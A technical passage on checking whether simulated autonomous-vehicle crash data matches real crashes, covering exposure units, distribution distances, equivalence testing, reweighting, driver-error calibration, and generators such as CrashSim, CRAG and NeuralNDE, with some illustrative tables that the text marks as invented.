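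Li, Cao and colleagues point out that simulators almost always randomise physical conditions independently, which makes dangerous combinations too rare. Suppose slippery roads, late braking and poor visibility each affect 1% of driving. If they were independent, all three would coincide in one moment in a million. Now suppose they occur only in storms, which make up 5% of driving, and each affects a fifth of that time. Each still affects 1% of driving, but all three coincide in one moment in 2,500, even if they are independent within a storm. A simulator that leaves out weather never produces this combination.

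### Real crash rates at different traffic densities

In the invented pilot used to choose density levels, crashes per 100 km rose steadily with density, from 0.9 to 22.2. Crash rates on real roads don't rise so simply with traffic. *Current Understanding of the Effects of Congestion on Traffic Accidents*, a review, describes an early study in which crashes per million vehicle miles rose until a road carried about 7,000 vehicles a day, then gradually fell. Studies based on hourly traffic often find the highest rates in very light and very heavy traffic.

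*COVID Lockdowns, Social Distancing, and Fatal Car Crashes* attributes the high rate on empty roads to speeding and inattention, and the high rate on full roads to cars being close together. The review's findings from three American states fit this explanation, since single-vehicle crashes became less common as traffic increased and multi-vehicle crashes became more common.

A simulated sweep of traffic density will probably lack the left side of the U, where crash rates are higher in light traffic, because an expert doesn't speed or daydream on an empty road. Steering noise with a fixed σ could produce a similar rise by pushing fast cars off the road more often, but the cause would be different.

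The horizontal axis matters too. *Will higher traffic flow lead to more traffic conflicts?* notes that one traffic volume can correspond to two densities, because a few fast cars and many slow ones can pass a point at the same rate. The table adds hourly figures to the earlier textbook model of speed and density:

| Vehicles per lane-km | Vehicles passing per hour | Conflicts per km driven (relative) | Conflicts per hour on 1 km of lane (relative) |
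|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,500 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 2,700 | 3 | 5.4 |
| 80 | 2,400 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 5 | 5.0 |

The first and last rows have the same volume but very different risks. The last column peaks at 80 vehicles per kilometre, above the density at which the most traffic gets through. *On the existence of network Macroscopic Safety Diagrams* reports that the frequency of real crashes between vehicles on urban roads also had a single peak above that density. So a rising simulated curve and a real curve with a peak can both be correct if the simulated curve counts crashes per kilometre driven and the real one counts crashes per hour on a road.

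Most published crash rates are per vehicle-kilometre or vehicle-mile, so a simulated rate needs the same unit to be comparable. In the pilot, crashes rose fourfold per episode but about 25-fold per kilometre from the lightest to the densest traffic.

Time can also be a sensible measure of exposure. The safety model in *Evaluating a Signalized Intersection Performance Using Unmanned Aerial Data* (2022) multiplies the crash rate per distance by the speed on a clear road to get a rate per hour. One crash per million kilometres at 100 km/h becomes one per 10,000 hours. At 20 km/h, a million kilometres takes 50,000 hours, so the model predicts five crashes over that distance. The model assumes that time in traffic causes crashes, so its output isn't independent evidence that congestion is dangerous.

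*RADE* (2025) increased both traffic density and driver riskiness at a simulated roundabout, and the crash rate rose from 7.3% to 88.9%. Because both changed together, the rise can't be compared with real data on how crash rates vary with density alone.

### How to compare simulated and real crashes

1. Choose real crashes from the same kind of road, with similar speed limits and vehicles. Decide whether the ego vehicle represents any driver in a crash or only the one who caused it.
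2. Apply the real database's reporting rule to the simulated crashes. For damage-only rear-end crashes and CISS, this could mean weighting each one by Morando's curve.
3. Weight the density settings by how much real driving happens at each. If 80%, 15% and 5% of kilometres are at the pilot's three lowest settings, the crash rate is 1.6 per 100 km. Counting the settings equally would give 3.9.
4. Tabulate the crash types and measure the distance between the two sets.
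5. Compare the full distributions of delta-v, speed and braking, as well as their averages.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the real crashes and, separately, the simulated maps.

The table shows step 4 with invented numbers:

| Crash type | 120 real crashes (%) | 415 simulated crashes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle hits the car ahead | 30 | 25 |
| Another car hits the ego vehicle from behind | 30 | 3 |
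| Sideswipe | 20 | 62 |
| Ego vehicle hits a barrier or other object | 15 | 8 |
| Other | 5 | 2 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 27 + 42 + 7 + 3)\% = 42\%$$

42% of the simulated crashes would have to change type to match the real mix. Two random samples of these sizes from the same population would typically differ by about 8%, or by about 14% with only 30 real crashes.

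*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses both this distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and, using base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is 0.19 in the example. Unlike the Kullback-Leibler divergence, it stays finite when a real crash type never occurs in the simulation.

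For a continuous quantity such as delta-v, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real crashes. If 60% of simulated crashes but only 25% of real ones have a delta-v below 10 km/h, the KS distance is at least 0.35. With 100 real crashes and a very large simulated set, the difference is significant under a standard test only if the distance is above about 0.14. A smaller distance may mean that there were too few real crashes to detect a difference.

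Wu, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation*, recommend testing whether simulated and real crash data are equivalent. The user decides beforehand what range of differences would be too small to matter, then estimates a 95% interval for the actual difference. The two datasets count as equivalent only if the whole interval falls within that range.

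They compared 866 GIDAS crashes with a synthetic American dataset, which they reweighted to imitate GIDAS's focus on injuries. One of their measures was the no-return time, the last moment when braking at 9 m/s² would have prevented the crash. For a car closing at a steady 10 m/s on a leader that holds its speed, this moment comes about 0.56 s before impact.

| Measure | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
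|---|---|---|
| Leading car's delta-v | No | No |
| No-return time | Yes | No |
| Leading car's hardest braking | Yes | Yes |
| Following car's hardest braking | Yes | No |

The two tests disagreed on delta-v and on the leading car's braking. For delta-v, the interval for the KS distance was 0.01 to 0.06, so its upper end was slightly over the strict limit of 0.05. The leading car's braking differed significantly, but the difference was within a looser limit of 0.15. Wu, Sander and colleagues chose these limits only to illustrate the method. In practice, the limits should depend on how much each measure affects the system under test.

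They also tested each measure separately, which can miss unrealistic combinations. A dataset could have the right speeds and the right gaps overall but pair the highest speeds with the wrong gaps.

### When unrealistic crashes still reveal real defects

A simulated crash can reveal a fault in a car's driving even if that crash would almost never happen on a real road. Few real pedestrians leave the kerb as quickly as those in Koren and colleagues' tests, but a car that stops only for people already in the road would also fail to respond to a child waiting at the kerb.

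This argument holds if the driving system could receive the same inputs on a real road, had a safe option, and chose a worse one. The first condition fails if the simulated tyres grip harder than real tyres can, or if a car appears from nowhere. The third condition often fails in crashes caused by action noise, because the noise can override a correct decision.

The builder can test a fault by gradually making the strange part of the scenario more ordinary, for example by slowing the pedestrian from 4 m/s to 1.5 m/s or replacing the background drivers with a different model. If the system still makes the same mistake, the fault probably matters on real roads. If the crash disappears after the first small change, it probably resulted more from the scenario than from the system's driving. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often faults found in unrealistic crashes later cause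 real ones.

The argument doesn't extend to counting crashes. Suppose system A has two realistic crashes and ten unrealistic ones in a test, while system B has six realistic and three unrealistic. B has fewer crashes in total, but A may well be safer on the road. All 21 crashes could still be worth investigating for faults.

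## Bringing simulated crashes closer to real ones

If the mix of simulated crashes is wrong, a builder can weight the crashes differently, change the simulation, or start from real crashes. Reweighting takes the least work because it requires no new simulation runs.

### Reweighting by crash type

In this invented example, a builder has 1,000 simulated crashes and knows the mix of real crashes on the same kind of road:

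| Crash type | Simulated (%) | Real (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 20 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Sideswipe | 50 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Road departure | 30 | 40 | 1.33 |

Each crash type's weight is its share of real crashes divided by its share of simulated crashes, as in importance sampling. If the average delta-v is 14 km/h in rear-end crashes, 6 km/h in sideswipes and 20 km/h in road departures, weighting raises the overall average from 11.8 to 15.2 km/h.

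Unequal weights reduce precision. The effective sample size is

$$\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{200 \times 2.25^2 + 500 \times 0.30^2 + 300 \times 1.33^2} \approx 629$$

so margins of error are about 26% wider than with 1,000 unweighted crashes. If the training software can't use weights, the builder can discard crashes instead. But that leaves only about 445: all 200 rear-end crashes, 67 sideswipes and 178 road departures.

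The loss is much greater when a crash type is scarce. If the simulation had produced 2% rear-end crashes, 60% sideswipes and 38% road departures, the effective sample size would be about 94, and the 20 rear-end crashes would carry 45% of the total weight. With no rear-end crashes, their weight would be undefined (45 divided by zero), so the builder would have to generate some.

Weighting each crash type also doesn't correct unrealistic behaviour within a type. In at least 22% of the real rear-end crashes described earlier, the following driver never braked. Suppose this happens in only four of the 200 simulated ones. A weight of 2.25 applies equally to all 200, so the share without braking stays at 2%. The builder could treat crashes without braking as a separate type and give each of the four a weight of about 25. Those four crashes would then make up a tenth of the weighted dataset, and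 anything odd about one of them would distort the results.

Wu, Flannagan and colleagues had gaps like this in their real crash data. For each crash drawn from the distribution they wanted, they found the most similar crashes in the data and divided a weight of 1 among them, giving the closest the largest share. In one dataset, 324 of 524 crashes received any weight. This method avoids dividing by zero, but it fills a gap with the most similar crashes available even if they are not very similar, so anyone using it should check how similar they are.

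### Calibrating traffic and driver errors

The next remedy is to change the simulation and run it again. Drone recordings and road sensors can supply the density and speed of real traffic, and the simulation should match both at once. In the invented pilot, a density setting of 0.3 gave 26 vehicles per lane-kilometre at 13 m/s. If a real road has that density at 22 m/s, changing the density setting won't help. The background drivers probably need a higher preferred speed or a different headway.

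For driver errors, Wu, Flannagan and colleagues used a model of how people brake before a rear-end crash. The modeled driver responds to looming, the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows on the retina. Evidence of danger builds up until the driver brakes, but more slowly while the driver looks away. The model's parameters came from 13 rear-end events in SHRP2. The lengths of the glances away came from ordinary driving in the same study, counting only the time after the TTC had fallen to 5 s.

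A builder can add a similar error to an expert by freezing what it observes for the length of a recorded glance. Suppose the ego vehicle is 50 m behind a car and closing at 10 m/s, so the TTC is 5 s:

| Time spent looking away | Gap left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 30 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| 4 s | 10 m | 5 m/s² |
| 4.5 s | 5 m | 10 m/s² |

If the car ahead holds its speed, only a glance away from the road of about 4.4 s or more makes a crash unavoidable on a dry road. Glances that long are rare, so most of these crashes will probably happen when the car ahead also brakes. Unlike steering noise, glancing away produces crashes in which the driver does not react until the crash is unavoidable.

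A statistic used to calibrate a simulation can't also be used to test it. If the builder lengthens the simulated driver's glances away from the road until the simulated crash rate equals the real one, the rates will match whether or not the driver's errors are realistic. The builder can still check the errors by comparing delta-v and crash types with real data, as long as the simulation wasn't tuned to match those too.

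### The Chalmers rear-end crashes

Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, mostly based at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars in Sweden, combined calibration with weighting to produce 5,000 rear-end crashes:

1. They weighted real crashes from several databases to form a reference dataset.
2. They fitted distributions to the starting speeds, the starting gap and each car's hardest braking, then drew 10,000 new combinations.
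3. They paired these with realistic speed profiles for the leading car and simulated the following driver.
4. They kept only simulations with a crash between 4.8 and 5.2 s after the start, because the real records covered the last five seconds.
5. They adjusted the weights of these crashes to match one reference distribution, then the next, and repeated the cycle up to 100 times.

The first step matters because crash databases contain errors as well as gaps. In the combined data on both cars, 15% of the following cars started at exactly 50 km/h, possibly because investigators assumed these cars were driving at the speed limit.

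Only two of 61 comparisons with the reference data showed a significant difference, and about three would be expected by chance. But the weights had been fitted to many of the same distributions, so the agreement mostly shows that the fitting worked.

Delta-v is a better test because the final weights weren't fitted to it. The KS distance between the simulated and real delta-v distributions was 0.12, which was not significant. However, the comparison used only 130 real crashes, and it wasn't a test on unseen crashes because data from them had also helped to build the simulation.

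In *Using Behavioral Cloning for Rear-End Crash Scenario Generation*, a master's thesis at Chalmers, Zhao (2024) trained networks to imitate these 5,000 crashes. The networks start from both cars' speeds and accelerations at impact and work backwards in steps of 0.05 s, predicting the accelerations over the preceding five seconds. One network generates the leading car's movements and a second generates the following car's response.

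Zhao sorted the original crashes into six groups by how the cars moved. After generating new crashes, he removed those that were too unlike every group and reweighted the rest to restore the groups' shares:

| Group | Test crashes (%) | Generated (%) | After selection and weighting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stationary, follower pulls away into it | 9.7 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| Both at constant speed | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
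| Leader at constant speed, follower brakes | 18.3 | 12.2 | 17.7 |
| Leader slows, follower doesn't | 13.5 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| Both brake, follower later | 55.4 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Leader speeds up then stops, follower speeds up then holds its speed | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

By the total variation distance, the mismatch fell from 7.6% to 2.5%. The rarest group, which came from a single original crash, almost disappeared.

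The speeds and the gap did not differ significantly from those in the test crashes at any point in the five seconds, but the following car's change of speed in the last second did differ. Zhao suspects that the selection step made this worse by removing some crashes in which the speed stayed constant. This difference would be a serious fault for a warning model, because the last second shows whether the driver reacted.

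A test on real crashes would be much harder to pass than Zhao's, which used a held-out 15% of the synthetic crashes. The networks received each test crash's speeds and accelerations at impact, which practically determined its delta-v. The rarest group contained only one crash, which appeared in the training, validation and test data.

The method also needs a lot of data. Networks trained on 1,500 crashes did about as well as those trained on 3,500, but those trained on 1,000 gave distorted results. Even 1,000 is far more than the 37 suitable crashes from SHRP2.

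### Starting from crash reports

Crash reports can supply types of crash that noise never produces, such as one in which another driver runs a red light. Li, Ding and colleagues built CrashAgent to convert American crash reports into simulated scenes. It uses models that can read both text and images, and works in three stages:

1. The first stage interprets the investigator's sketch. It cuts the drawing into simpler pieces, because these models often miscount lanes in a complicated picture.
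2. The second stage builds the road.
3. The third stage assembles the vehicles' actions from 42 standard elements. A search then chooses speeds and timings so that the right vehicles collide in the right order and the others stay apart.

Of the scenes generated from 50 reports, 92% contained a crash, compared with 8% when a model wrote the whole script. The search is designed to find a collision, so the 92% measures how often it succeeds, not whether the speeds are right. The vehicles' relative starting positions were correct in more than 60% of cases, compared with less than 20% without the third stage. In a separate test on 100 reports, the number of lanes was right only about half the time.

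Li, Ding and colleagues checked the scenes against the reports used to generate them, not against separate crashes. Some of the cars in the same database carried recorders that stored their speed before impact. Researchers could run a stricter test by withholding those recordings from CrashAgent and then comparing them with the speeds it generated.

A builder can start from such a scene, place the expert in one of the vehicles, and add noise or a long glance. The expert will often avoid the original crash, so the dataset will include both outcomes of the same dangerous situation.

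### Learning risky behaviour from crash data

In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) used real crashes to choose how a dangerous vehicle should behave. They kept 144 crash scenes from about 1,000 surveillance videos, leaving out unavoidable collisions and videos that were hard to interpret. Image-recognition software estimated the road users' paths, and people labelled 385 of these by role and behaviour. In 83 of the 117 actions labelled unsafe, the road user neither braked nor swerved, which fits the earlier finding that many real drivers don't react.

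RCG first learns from a large set of ordinary driving, then adjusts to the crash scenes. An existing program proposes several paths for a vehicle near the ego vehicle, and RCG picks the one that most resembles real unsafe behaviour. Driving policies trained against these vehicles succeeded 9.2% more often on average across seven tests. This shows that the scenes were useful for training, but not whether they match crashes that RCG had never used.

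In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (December 2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues aimed for more control over the type of crash. Despite the title, their experiments used no recorded human crashes. For motorways, they took a car that had just changed lane and combined it with vehicles that had passed the same place at other times, so that the cars overlapped. For junctions, they ran a traffic model until its vehicles collided. They collected 7,000 dangerous states for each of three crash types in each setting.

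The CRAG method compresses each state into five numbers, which separate the crash types much more cleanly than the original positions and speeds. During a simulation, it picks a nearby vehicle that is already in a risky position. It then slightly adjusts the network that predicts the vehicle's path, pushing the prediction towards the requested type of crash.

The baseline in the table selects the most dangerous of the network's existing predictions. Lu and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on the motorway.

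| Requested crash | Any collision, baseline (%) | Any collision, CRAG (%) | Requested type, baseline (%) | Requested type, CRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, left sideswipe | 1.7 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 14.7 |
| Motorway, right sideswipe | 2.9 | 15.0 | 0.7 | 11.0 |
| Motorway, frontal | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Junction, left sideswipe | 5.2 | 16.0 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Junction, right sideswipe | 4.6 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
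| Junction, frontal | 5.6 | 19.3 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

CRAG was good at producing sideswipes on the motorway, but it produced frontal crashes there less often than the baseline did. At the junction, most of its collisions were not of the requested type. Lu and colleagues measured realism by comparing the vehicles' final positions with those in the artificial crashes that CRAG had learned from. They did not compare them with unseen or real crashes, and they leave realistic accident data to future work.

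### NeuralNDE and what followed

The most demanding remedy is a traffic model that drives normally and also crashes as often, and in the same ways, as real traffic. Yan and colleagues attempted this with NeuralNDE in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023). Their main example was a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

In Yan and colleagues' simulator, a network trained on recorded traffic predicts how all the vehicles will move next. When a prediction contains a conflict, a second component lets it happen with a probability based on how often such crashes occur in reality. Otherwise, another network replaces the dangerous movement with a safe one. Yan and colleagues reported realistic crash rates, types and severities, as well as speeds, distances and yielding.

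The simulated and real crash rates agree partly because the model uses real crash frequencies to control which conflicts it allows. Comparisons of severity and near misses are more informative because they also depend on how accurately the model reproduces vehicle movements. NeuralNDE also needs detailed traffic recordings and crash records for each site, and its success at one roundabout doesn't show that it would work at another without them.

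Shuo Feng and Xintao Yan, who helped develop NeuralNDE, later worked on methods that produce crashes on request, Feng on CRAG and Yan on CrashSim. Neither method tries to reproduce a site's crash rate. This makes the task easier, but the number of crashes produced can't be used to estimate how often they would happen in real traffic.

### CrashSim and nuCrash

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (October 2026) introduces CrashSim, which transfers patterns from real crashes into recordings of ordinary traffic. The recordings come from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 20-second urban scenes.

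First, the language model GPT-4o receives an overhead picture and a description of a scene. Using statistics on real crash types, it picks a vehicle that could plausibly endanger the ego vehicle and suggests how. CrashSim then searches a library of crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, first by type of conflict, then by individual event, and then for an 8 s segment of one event. The first 2 s of the segment should resemble what the vehicle is already doing, and the next 6 s provide a pattern for it to follow. If no segment is similar enough, CrashSim uses no pattern.

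The pattern consists of the distance travelled, $\Delta\ell_j$, and the change of heading, $\Delta\theta_j$, in each half second. CrashSim applies these from the vehicle's current position $p_0$ and heading $\theta_0$:

$$p_j = p_{j-1} + \Delta\ell_j\begin{bmatrix}\cos(\theta_{j-1}+\tfrac12\Delta\theta_j)\\ \sin(\theta_{j-1}+\tfrac12\Delta\theta_j)\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \theta_j = \theta_{j-1}+\Delta\theta_j$$

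If the recorded car covered 6 m while turning 0.1 rad to the left, the new car also covers 6 m and moves 0.3 m to its left. The distances stay the same, so the recorded car needs to have been moving at a similar speed.

A diffusion model trained on ordinary nuScenes driving then generates the movements of all surrounding vehicles. In the model's last few steps, CrashSim steers the dangerous vehicle towards the recorded pattern and a conflict with the ego vehicle. It also encourages a plausible route and penalises leaving the road or hitting anyone else. Another guidance term matches the times when the recorded driver noticed the risk and began an emergency response. Simple rules estimate those times from measures such as TTC and braking.

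In CrashSim, the dangerous vehicle usually braked before impact, as real drivers did. In STRIVE, described earlier, and LD-scene, which uses a language model to guide a diffusion model, it usually kept accelerating towards the ego vehicle. CrashSim's drivers still respond too briefly, as emergency responses made up 22% of the sequence leading to a crash, compared with 32% in the real crashes.

The total variation distance between the simulated and real mixes of five broad crash categories was 0.093. Lane-change crashes were too common in the simulation because nuScenes contains many vehicles in neighbouring lanes.

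Without the crash library, the share of emergency responses fell from 22% to 12%, and awareness of the risk came later. Without GPT-4o's analysis of the scene, the distance between the simulated and real crash mixes rose from 0.093 to 0.281. The library therefore mainly improves behaviour within a crash, while GPT-4o mainly improves the mix. Reweighting could provide some of GPT-4o's improvement with much less computation, but it couldn't replace the library.

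These results don't show how CrashSim would compare with unseen crashes. GPT-4o receives real crash-type statistics before choosing a conflict, and the library comes from the same SHRP2 reconstructions that describe real behaviour before impact. The paper doesn't describe holding back any crashes from the library for testing.

The researchers used CrashSim to make nuCrash, a dataset of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, then tested five driving planners on it. On a normalised scale, the gap between the best and worst planners was 0.08 in the ordinary traffic of the original nuScenes scenes, but 0.58 in the dangerous situations of nuCrash. One planner trained by imitation drove smoothly but often reacted late or not at all when the car ahead slowed. A rule-based planner made abrupt, unstable manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

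GPT-4o also wrote diagnoses of the planners' weaknesses and suggested improvements, such as more training on cars ahead that brake. The researchers didn't test this advice by retraining the planners, and they call its explanations of the causes fairly coarse.

The researchers built the scenarios around the ego vehicle's recorded path and kept them fixed for all five planners. If a planner brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the planned conflict may not happen, or a vehicle behind may fail to react. The researchers list more reactive traffic as future work. Until then, a large gap between planners' results is useful for finding faults, but it doesn't establish which planner would crash less on real roads.

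### Keeping real crashes for a final test

Anyone using these remedies can set aside some real crashes before choosing weights, fitting driver errors or filling a library. As with simulated data, all the material from one crash, including overlapping 8 s pieces, has to stay on the same side of the split.

Small datasets make this difficult. With 120 real crashes, a builder might use 80 for calibration and 40 for testing. For the five crash types in the earlier comparison, two samples of these sizes from the same population would typically differ by about 12% by chance, so the test would reveal only large errors. The builder can make better use of the crashes by dividing them into five groups of 24, calibrating on four groups and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each group has been used for testing.

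Crashes from another region or a later year are a harder test of the calibration, because they also show whether it works beyond the roads and drivers that supplied the data.
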